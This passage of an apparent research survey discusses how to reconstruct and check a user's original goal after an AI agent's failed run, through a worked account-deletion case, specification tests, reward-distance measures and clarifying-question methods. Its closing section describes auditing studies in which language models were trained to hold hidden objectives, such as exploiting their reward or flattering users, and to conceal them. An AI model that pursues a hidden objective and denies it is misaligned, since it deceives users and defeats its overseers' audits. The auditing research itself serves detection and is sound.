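One of their examples resembles a failed run. The recorded task is "Delete all emails from sender X", but the inbox has none. The person looks and then stops, so nobody could tell from the recording that they meant to delete anything. Cohen and colleagues treat labels like this as noise. They removed clearly irrelevant statements from the labels before testing, and had experts write new descriptions of 100 Android runs. Their best small-model method scored 0.70 against the experts' descriptions and 0.60 against the dataset's labels.

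That makes sense for software that summarises what a user did. An investigator, however, wants to recover the original goal, "delete all emails from sender X", because the run doesn't show it. A model that learns to match the cleaned-up descriptions may get better at describing behaviour without getting better at recovering lost goals.

Two papers from 2026 do start from failed runs, but they replace the original goal with one that the run achieved, as in the hindsight relabelling described earlier. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two language-model judges each give high confidence that the run achieves it. *AgentBrew* (2026) first deletes the agent's written reasoning, because the agent wrote it with the original instruction in mind and might, for instance, have described progress where a tool returned an error.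 Someone trying to recover the original instruction would want to keep that reasoning.

Both methods start with failed runs and their original instructions, so they already have most of what a proper test would need. Researchers could hide the instruction, have people or models infer it from the rest of the record, and score the answers with the satisfaction relation. Neither paper does this. The 80% and 76% come from successful runs, and accuracy on failed runs could be considerably lower. Even a good score would only show that people or models can recover the instruction, which may leave out part of the user's goal.

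### Too strict and too loose

Goals can be compared more exactly when they are written as formal specifications, which a computer can check. A stated goal is *too strict* if it forbids something intended and *too loose* if it allows something not intended, and the same goal can be both.

In his 2026 article, Lahiri describes how to measure both errors using only tests, each of which pairs an input with a correct output:

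1. Check whether the specification accepts every correct output. If it rejects one, it is too strict.
2. Change each correct output into a wrong one, and check how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. If it accepts some, it is too loose.

Acceptance criteria from before the run could supply the correct outputs, as long as nobody used them to write the specification.

#### A specification that experts called strong

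Lahiri's example uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that programs meet their specifications. The task was to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", the highest of their three grades.

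For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The specification accepts that result and rejects one containing only 6. But it also accepts [4], [5] and an empty list, because neither condition requires the result to include every shared element. It rejected only 60% of the wrong outputs in the test. The repair replaced "only if" with "if and only if" in the condition "an element is in the result only if both lists contain it".

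The same mistake is easy to make in plain language. "Delete only dormant accounts" sounds much like the manager's request, but an agent that deleted nothing would satisfy it.

By his 2024 paper, Lahiri had applied the method to 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. The scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, but he found at least three specifications labelled strong that were too loose. In three other tasks, the specification seemed to fail on a correct output because someone had miscopied the test. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. So when a reconstruction disagrees with a record, the mistake may be in the record.

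#### Choosing good wrong answers

The second check is only as good as the wrong outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, illustrate this with a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. They compare two specifications:

- The looser one covers only non-empty lists and requires the answer to be at least as large as every element.
- The tighter one also requires the answer to be an element of the list.

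| List | Wrong answer | Looser specification | Tighter specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 (the sum) | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The looser specification rejects one of the four wrong answers and the tighter one rejects three. If the test had included only the first row, both would have scored perfectly. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a perfect score as ambiguous and ask a language model to look for mistakes that the existing wrong answers don't cover.

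They get their correct outputs by running an existing program, so the score measures how well a specification fits that program. They point out that the score doesn't reveal intent missing from the code. In the deletion case, using the agent's own output as the standard would make all 1,000 deletions correct by definition.

Researchers can also test a specification on deliberately faulty programs. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of finding the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or returning −1 if none exists. One faulty program stops searching too early, so given 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, it returns −1 instead of the correct position, 1 (counting from zero). A specification that always permits −1 would let this program pass.

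Dai and colleagues accept a specification only if a model writes equivalent versions of it in two differently structured formal languages. Excluding specifications that were too strict on the tests, those accepted by this method rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on one benchmark and 96.2% on another, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the strongest alternative method.

By this kind of check, the manager's test is too loose whichever goal she had. An agent that deleted the entire customer database would pass, because no accounts with an old login would remain.

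We can check a reconstruction in the same way. If she wanted A and the investigator settled on B, then B is too strict because it forbids 80 deletions she intended, and too loose because it accepts a database in which those 80 accounts remain. A vaguer reconstruction, "delete the dormant free accounts and do whatever you like with the dormant paying ones", would be too loose but not too strict.

#### Opposite uses of "sound" and "complete"

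Researchers often call these properties *soundness* and *completeness*, but they don't agree on which is which. For Lahiri and for Huang and colleagues, a sound specification isn't too strict, and a complete one isn't too loose. Dai and colleagues use the words the other way round, so they would call the specification that always permits −1 complete but unsound, while Lahiri would call it sound but incomplete. It therefore helps to check each paper's definitions before comparing scores.

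### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Sometimes the reconstruction and the record are both reward functions, for example when a designer has kept an earlier reward function that she tested carefully. Comparing them by subtracting one set of numbers from the other can be badly misleading.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why directly comparing the numbers in two reward functions is a poor way to tell whether they express the same goal. If one function awards 1 point for each correct deletion and another awards 100, the numbers are far apart, but both functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. If one function awards 0.01 points for a deletion and another takes away 0.01, the numbers are almost identical, but the rankings are reversed.

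Training an agent on each reward function and comparing the agents' behavior isn't reliable either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three destinations and a learned reward function that swaps the last two. An agent trained on either the user's ranking or the learned function goes to the first destination, so the two look the same. If that destination later becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned function goes to the one the user likes least.

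#### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues' solution is a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the reward functions directly. It has two steps.

The first step removes *shaping*, which is extra reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s is the situation before an action, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ gives each situation a number. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Shaping can help an agent to learn by rewarding progress, but it doesn't change which behaviour is best, since the bonuses cancel out along the way. To remove it, EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action *a* with

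C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y)]

where X and Y are situations drawn at random, U is an action drawn at random, and E is the average over these draws.

The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two functions' adjusted rewards, over a chosen collection of situations and actions called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

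A distance of 0 means the adjusted rewards rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 means they are exact opposites. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the distance.

#### A worked case

This example covers only dormant accounts, which the agent can delete or keep. The decision about one account doesn't affect the next, so we can set γ to 0. For each type of account, the first step then amounts to averaging the rewards for deleting and keeping it, and subtracting that average from both.

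| Action | Reward under A | Adjusted | Reward under B | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a free account | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep a free account | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Delete a paying account | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Keep a paying account | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The adjusted rewards are the same for free accounts and opposite for paying ones. If a fraction *p* of the accounts are paying, and the coverage distribution gives deleting and keeping equal weight, the correlation is 1 − 2*p*, so the distance is √*p*.

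For the 1,000 accounts that the agent deleted, p is 0.08 and the distance between A and B is 0.28. In the manager's sample, both are 0. If half of the dormant accounts were paying, the distance would be 0.71. The two goals are the same in all three cases, but the distance between them depends heavily on how many separating cases the coverage distribution contains.

The adjustment also works as intended, because the adjusted rewards would stay the same if a designer who wanted A had added 3 points for every paying account, whatever the agent did with it.

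#### What the distance can miss

Gleave and colleagues demonstrate the coverage problem with a reward function called Mirage, which they designed to defeat such methods. It is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot in a maze, where it gives a higher reward than the real destination. When they collected situations from an agent moving at random, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 for a learned reward that worked well. With situations from an expert agent, which rarely went near the spot, Mirage's distance was almost zero. A mixture of the two agents visited the spot more often, and the distance rose to 0.397.

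EPIC does come with a guarantee. It limits the *regret*, which is how much reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function perfectly:

regret ≤ 16K × (size of the true rewards) × D / (1 − γ)

For every event, K times its frequency in the coverage distribution must be at least its frequency in the trained agents' runs. Dormant paying accounts have a frequency of zero in the manager's sample, but the agent encounters them in the real database, so no K is large enough. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and we can't infer anything about the 80 accounts from the distance of 0.

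The distance also depends on the size of each function's penalty for a mistake. If B subtracted 10 points for deleting a paying account, instead of the 1 point in the table, the distance over the 1,000 accounts would rise from 0.28 to 0.69, even though both versions of B lead to the same deletions. The larger penalty could matter if the agent had to weigh risks, but the higher distance would mislead someone who only wants to know which accounts to delete.

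Other researchers have criticised EPIC on more general grounds. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates a learned reward in situations unlike those it was trained on, where its values may be inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues point out that EPIC's guarantee depends on the size of the reward numbers. They would prefer it to depend on the difference in reward between the best and worst ways of behaving, because a loss that is small compared with the reward numbers can be large compared with that difference. They also prove that EPIC can give a positive distance between two reward functions that rank all behaviour identically.

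Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also ignores differences in how a reward function divides reward among an action's possible results, as long as the average is unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both sufficient and necessary for low regret. They call these properties soundness and completeness, a third meaning for each word. Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

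STARC distances can be hard to estimate in larger environments. In a simulation of a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two reward functions whose true distance is 0. The estimates still put the tested functions in the expected order, so they were more useful for ranking candidates than for deciding whether a particular candidate was right.

### Opening the manager's note

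The investigator now unseals the planning note, which dates from before the run. In it, the manager refers to a retention rule that requires the firm to delete the data of customers it hasn't seen for a year.

This favours A because the rule gives the manager a reason to delete every dormant account, even if the customer is still paying. That includes dormant accounts with unspent credit, which neither the request nor the complaints mentioned. The note shows that she had the rule in mind when she planned the job, whereas the rule alone would only show what the firm had to do.

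The note is not quite conclusive, because the rule might exempt customers with a current contract or count a monthly payment as contact, and the manager might have known this without writing it down. The investigator should therefore also read the rule. Until then, suppose the chance of finding such a note is 0.4 if the manager wanted A and 0.02 if she wanted B or C (delete only accounts that their holders had closed). The table shows the updated probabilities for the first investigator, who had allowed that people may regret getting what they asked for, and for the second, who had assumed that they hardly ever do.

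| Goal | First investigator, before the note | After | Second investigator, before the note | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.03 | less than 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The first investigator's leading candidate was B, so as a single best guess the reconstruction failed the check, though only modestly, because the investigator had kept A at 0.39. A and B had been level at 0.49 before the manager's objection, which moved the probabilities in the wrong direction. Evidence can do this even when the investigator weighs it sensibly. The second investigator ends up favouring A but still gives B a probability of 0.30, mostly left over from hindsight bias.

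If A is right, the manager's request and test led the agent to the goal she had at the time, and she changed her mind after customers complained.

Rewording the old request wouldn't fix a misunderstanding, because there wasn't one. She may well want to keep the paying accounts next time, but she would first have to check whether the retention rule allows it.

#### Counting separating cases

An investigator who had concluded that the goal was B might still report a high agreement rate. The last row of this table assumes that the firm also has 9,000 active accounts, which a system pursuing either goal would leave alone.

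| Accounts compared | How often A and B agree |
|---|---|
| The manager's sample | 100% |
| The 1,000 deleted accounts | 92% |
| The 80 dormant paying accounts | 0% |
| The deleted accounts plus 9,000 active ones | 99.2% |

B agrees with A on 920 of the 1,000 deletions and is wrong about all 80 disputed ones. Adding active accounts raises the agreement rate without testing B any further. The overall rate would help estimate how much damage an agent would do by following the wrong goal, but it is a poor way to find out which goal is right.

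A better check uses only separating cases:

1. For each pair of candidate goals, write down concrete cases on which they demand different behaviour. Do this before opening the record.
2. Look up what the record requires in each case. If it doesn't cover a case, mark the case as untested.
3. Report how many separating cases the record decided, and how many of those the reconstruction got right.

Successes are best counted by kind of case. The 80 dormant paying accounts all involve the same question, so getting them right counts as one success. For A and C, a useful case is a dormant free account that its holder never closed. The right answer also follows from the note in that case, because the retention rule would require the firm to delete the account.

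## Checking the reconstructed goal when no record exists

Suppose the manager never wrote the planning note. The investigator then has nothing from before the run to compare the reconstruction with and has to ask someone, most obviously the manager. Lahiri argues that only a specification's author can say whether it matches what they meant. But the manager has now read the complaints, and hindsight bias may have changed her memory of what she wanted.

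She may not have known everything the job required, either. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that in 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later turned out to be necessary. In the paper's running example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the payments that timed out had gone through, so retrying them would charge customers twice.

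Questions about particular cases can bring out wishes that a person would never think to state. This user would probably have repeated his instruction if someone had asked what he wanted, but he would have said no if asked whether a customer who has already paid should pay again.

### Whom to ask

Besides asking the manager, the investigator can ask a colleague who knows her work but hasn't heard about the complaints, and review her own past decisions.

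Suppose the investigator asks whether the clean-up should delete an account that has a paid subscription and no login for 400 days. The right answer is "delete" under goal A (delete every dormant account), but "keep" under B (keep the paying ones) and C (delete only accounts that their holders had closed). The colleague answers wrongly 5% of the time. The manager would say "keep" with probability 0.95 if she had wanted B or C, but also with probability 0.6 if she had wanted A, for the same reasons she might have objected.

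The probabilities start at 0.49 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.02 for C. They don't account for her objection, because her answer would mostly repeat it.

| Who answers | Probability of A after "delete" | Probability of B after "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, wrong 5% of the time | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Colleague, wrong 20% of the time | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Manager | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The manager would probably say "keep" whatever she had wanted, so that answer moves B only from 0.49 to 0.60. "Delete" would be much stronger evidence, because it would be awkward to admit with 80 customers complaining.

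An error rate of 5% is optimistic, because the colleague may report what they would have done instead of what the manager wanted. The investigator can estimate the rate by asking the colleague about earlier decisions by the manager whose outcomes are on file. The colleague must also not have heard about the 80 angry customers, and such news travels quickly in a small firm. A second colleague helps only if the two aren't relying on the same remark by the manager.

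Her past decisions have the advantage that the complaints can't have changed them. For example, she may have had to decide what to do when the card on a long-dormant account expired. Telling staff to close such accounts would favour A, while having them chase the payment would favour B. The investigator still chooses which decisions to look at, so it is best to write down what would support each goal before searching the files.

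### Asking about cases

Describing an account to the manager and asking what should happen to it is a better check than asking "Did you want to protect paying customers?" Most managers would say yes to that question, including many who wanted every dormant account removed, because they can value paying customers in general and still not want to keep accounts that nobody uses.

| Account | A | B | C |
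|---|---|---|---|
| Paying, no login for 400 days, still open | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| Free, no login for 400 days, still open | Delete | Delete | Keep |
| Free, last login a week ago, closed by its holder since | Keep | Keep | Delete |
| Free, logged in yesterday, still open | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The first three rows are separating cases. The last row is not, but it is a useful check on the witness, because someone who answers "delete" there has probably misread the question. Including cases like the last one also makes the disputed case less conspicuous.

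#### TiCoder

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied this way of asking in programming. Their system, TiCoder, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's description and writes many candidate programs, along with tests that each pair an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
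3. The user approves the test, rejects it or calls it undefined. In one version, a user who rejects a test also supplies the right output.
4. TiCoder drops the programs that conflict with the answer and picks another test.

The score for a test is the number of programs in the smaller group divided by the number in the larger. An even split scores 1, and either answer then eliminates half the candidates. A test on which all the programs agree scores 0.

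In the user study, 15 programmers each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five suggested programs, four of them faulty, and the programmer had to find the correct one. The average score was 0.40 when the assistant only listed the programs, 0.84 when programmers first approved or rejected two tests, and 0.64 when they supplied the outputs themselves. Only the improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant.

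One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Approving an answer seems easier than supplying one, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if they had been shown it. An investigator should therefore offer "keep" and "delete" side by side instead of proposing one of them.

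A wrong answer does more damage in TiCoder than in the calculation above, because it permanently removes every correct program. An investigator who allows for a 5% error rate still assigns B a probability of 0.05 after the colleague says "delete", and later evidence can raise it again.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two sets of short programming problems, using a program that knew the right answers in place of a user. On one set, GPT-4-32k's first choice was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question and only 84% after five. For the version where users supply outputs, the paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions, but the seven models in its table average about 33. These gains are upper limits, since the simulated user never makes a mistake.

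The programmers in the study had the task description in front of them. They showed that people can apply a goal they know to specific cases, which is different from remembering a goal after a failure.

#### Active Inverse Reward Design

TiCoder treats every candidate as equally likely, whereas Active Inverse Reward Design, a method by Mindermann and colleagues, uses the candidates' probabilities to choose questions. The designer answers a series of small questions, picking the best of a few reward functions each time, instead of writing one reward function herself. After each answer, the method updates the probabilities by inverse reward design.

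In the paper's flight example, the designer forgot to say that she dislikes overnight flights. The method offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would book an overnight flight for $6 and the other a daytime flight for $8. She picks the second, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. Neither flight is her favourite, but comparing two inferior options reveals preferences that the best option doesn't. Ordinary inverse reward design would learn only which behaviour is best in the designer's environment.

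To choose each question, the method looks for the largest *expected information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | goal)

H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is high when we can't predict the answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if we knew the goal, averaged over the candidate goals. Subtracting it keeps us from choosing questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the person would be guessing.

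Asking the colleague who errs 5% of the time about the paying account has an expected gain of 0.71 bits. Asking about the dormant free account has an expected gain of only 0.07 bits, because A and B imply the same answer and C is already very unlikely. TiCoder's score would be the same for both questions, since each separates one candidate from the other two. Asking the manager about the paying account instead would yield about 0.14 bits.

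These figures are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the investigator put C at 0.02 because of a mistake about the manager's sample, a question about C would be worth more than calculated. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) also measures the value of questions by expected information, but it treats all remaining solutions as equally likely because a language model's probabilities may be biased.

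Mindermann and colleagues tested their method with simulated designers, who answered 20 questions about choosing flights or moving around a grid. The researchers then measured how well the inferred reward worked in 100 new environments. After about five answers, even randomly chosen questions with few options led to better results than ordinary inverse reward design, and questions chosen for how much information they would provide did better still. Questions with many options did best at the start, but those with few options eventually overtook them. No real designer took part, so the experiments don't show whether people find such questions easy to answer.

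The method can't reveal how the designer values something absent from the environment she is looking at. Questions built from the manager's sample would therefore never have covered the disputed point. The investigator has to take cases from the failed run or invent them.

### Letting a language model choose the questions

Several newer papers automate the choice of questions to ask users who haven't fully explained what they want. *CLAIM* (2026) drafts several questions, simulates an answer to each, and keeps the question that most reduces disagreement among the replies of a group of models. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a model to produce informative questions directly, because calculating the information gain for every possible goal and answer would take too much computation.

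Untrained models are less reliable at this. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites research in which language models playing twenty questions asked poor questions and lost track of what they had learned. It seems safer to have a model suggest cases and do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, which takes a few minutes for three goals.

An informative question is useless if the person can't answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from software problem reports and compared the questions that models asked about them. Questions that could be answered from the full report tended to be about something small, concrete and visible, such as "Which Python version?", while those that couldn't were more often like "What is the optimal version?"

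Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask relevant questions that people can answer. A separate coding agent received the answers and tried to fix the problem.

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

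CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, with a difference of three problems out of 250, but asked far fewer questions. When the researchers removed the training reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. The answers came from a simulation based on the full report. Unlike the manager, the simulation doesn't reinterpret what was wanted after a bad result.

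The question "Should this account go?" is concrete, but "How did you weigh a tidy database against subscription income?" may be about something she never weighed. The investigator should accept "I don't know" as an answer and not press for more. If a colleague who knows her well says she never thought about such accounts, that is some evidence that her goal left open what should happen to them.

#### Noticing that a goal is missing

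All these calculations divide the probability among the goals on the list. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe a way to detect that the list is incomplete. A language model plays a person with each candidate goal, as well as a person with no stated goal, and the system measures how probable the user's actual words would be in each case. If the words are most probable for the person with no stated goal, the system looks for new goals to add.

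In one example, the system starts with two candidate goals, that the user wants cocoa or that the user wants noodles, and the user asks for something refreshing. Neither goal makes that request likely, so the system proposes others. Language models played the users in tests of the system.

An investigator can do the same without a model. Suppose the colleague answers, "Not yet, she always warns people first." None of A, B and C would have led the investigator to expect this answer, and recording it as "keep" would raise the probability of B for no good reason. The investigator should instead add the goal of deleting dormant accounts after a warning email, give it a starting probability, and go back over the earlier evidence.

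### Running the system again

The investigator can also test the reconstruction by giving it to the system as an instruction:

1. Write the reconstructed goal as a request, without mentioning the failure.
2. Run the system on a copy of the original database, restored to its state before the deletions, and on new cases that include separating ones.
3. Check that each run did what the request called for. A run that didn't tells us about the system, not about the goal.
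4. Show the results to the manager, and separately to the uninformed colleague, and ask whether they are what she wanted at the time.

Nobody appears to have tested this procedure as a check on a reconstructed goal, although there is evidence about some of its parts.

If the manager accepts the results, the statement is clear enough for the system to act on, and the outcome suits her now. The firm needs to know this before the next clean-up, but it is much weaker evidence about the original goal. Suppose the reconstruction is B and the rerun keeps the 80 accounts. The manager is pleased, but she would probably be pleased even if she had wanted A on the day and changed her mind since. The colleague's acceptance is stronger evidence of the original goal.

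Another reason success on the original case alone is weak evidence is that many wrong goals would pass. "Delete dormant accounts except these 80" would pass, and so would B, whether or not she also wanted to protect accounts with unspent credit.

Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that fixing the visible failure often leaves the underlying requirement unmet. They built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover by reading the project's files or running experiments. A simulated user started with a partial understanding of the task. When the agent's work violated a requirement, the user saw one consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and revised the instruction. The agent could submit up to four times, and the researchers checked its work against a separate set of cases that it never saw.

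Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one, and the feedback did not eliminate the difference. One common failure was to fix the reported instance but miss the rule behind it, which a check of that instance alone would not have caught.

Someone who hasn't seen the reconstruction should choose the new cases, because an investigator who believes in B will tend to think of cases that B handles well. The new cases could include a dormant account with credit, an account whose subscription ends tomorrow, and a second database with a different mix of customers.

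A failed rerun doesn't necessarily count against the reconstructed goal. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, the agent solved only 41.6% of the problems even with the full report. Current systems would do better, and deleting rows is easier than repairing software, but the investigator still has to find out why the rerun failed before blaming the reconstruction.

In a more informative version, the investigator runs the system twice, once with A as the instruction and once with B, and shows the colleague both results in random order. The investigator then asks which result the manager would have wanted, without revealing which one the investigator favours. The idea of comparing two options comes from Active Inverse Reward Design, but this version is also untested for this purpose.

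### Testing the investigator on known goals

A firm that investigates many failures could measure how often its investigators, whether people or language models, recover the right goal. It would take tasks whose full goal somebody wrote down beforehand, cause a failure, hide the goal, and have the investigator reconstruct it. It could score the reconstruction against the written goal on separating cases, or by whether the two statements satisfy each other. Nobody seems to have built this complete test either, but researchers have built most of its parts.

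One way to create the failure is to make the specification incomplete. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 write three incomplete versions of each of 500 problem reports, and the full reports are still available. Liu and colleagues' tasks would also work, since the opening instruction never covers more than two of the five requirements. The full reports contain what their writers asked for, whereas Liu and colleagues' requirements come from the project, and the user may never have thought of them. Recovering those requirements is therefore closer to finding out what the task needed than what the person wanted.

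The other way is to leave the specification unchanged and introduce a fault into the run. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this to test language models that judge whether a run went well. In its simulated support desk, a script handles refund requests correctly. A program then changes one step, for example by issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, and replays the run. This produced 400 runs with exact labels, 300 with one fault and 100 with none.

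One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault leave the reply exactly as it was, so this judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, because it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

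which is zero for this judge on those four types. Another judge, based on a smaller model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, and its paired discrimination was also about zero. When the first judge's model could see every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of the 100 clean runs.

These judges knew the request and the written procedure, so the test measured whether they could find a fault, not whether they could recover a goal. But a test of reconstruction could have the same problem. If most of the hidden goals contain a sensible exception, like the one for paying customers, an investigator who always adds one will score well without reading the file.

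We can guard against this by using matched pairs of cases with the same request, where the person who wrote the request wanted A in one case and B in the other. An investigator who answers B both times should get no credit for the pair, even though one answer is right. The files in a pair must also differ in a way a careful reader could find, such as an old message about expired cards. If investigators also reconstruct the goal from the undamaged run, we can see how much of the difficulty comes from the failure.

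Some pairs should contain no such clue, to test whether the investigator admits to not knowing. The Brier score can measure this by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities given and the truth, which is 1 for the right goal and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Suppose two investigators each give the same answer both times on a pair without a clue. One who reports 0.49 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.02 for anything else averages 0.50, while one who reports 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B averages 0.91. Counting only the best guess would rate the two about equally.

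Artificial failures may also be easier to detect than real ones. Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 cases. Automatic checks found problems in 13, all of which had stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had inserted. The sample is small, but a firm should include some real failures in its test.

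#### Models with a planted objective

Other researchers plant an objective in a model and test whether auditors can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective of exploiting its reward, and three identified the objective.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues then made the test repeatable in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) by replacing the human teams with AI agents. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess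 was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which had a second model write many varied text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest.

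These audits recover what a model pursues, or at least how it tends to behave, and the people who trained it supply the right answer. They don't test whether anyone can work out what a user wanted. An auditor can also give a model thousands of prompts, starting afresh each time, while the manager can answer only a few questions before she works out what the investigator suspects, which may affect her later answers.

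Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis, and this probably applies to both kinds of investigation. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behaviour for an attempt to please the user. Similarly, someone who finds the manager's instruction to close accounts with expired cards could mistake it for concern about unpaid bills and never consider that she wanted unused accounts gone.

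Allowing ten guesses also makes the success rates look better than they would in an investigation like the manager's. With only three goals on the list, anyone allowed three guesses would always be right if the list was complete.
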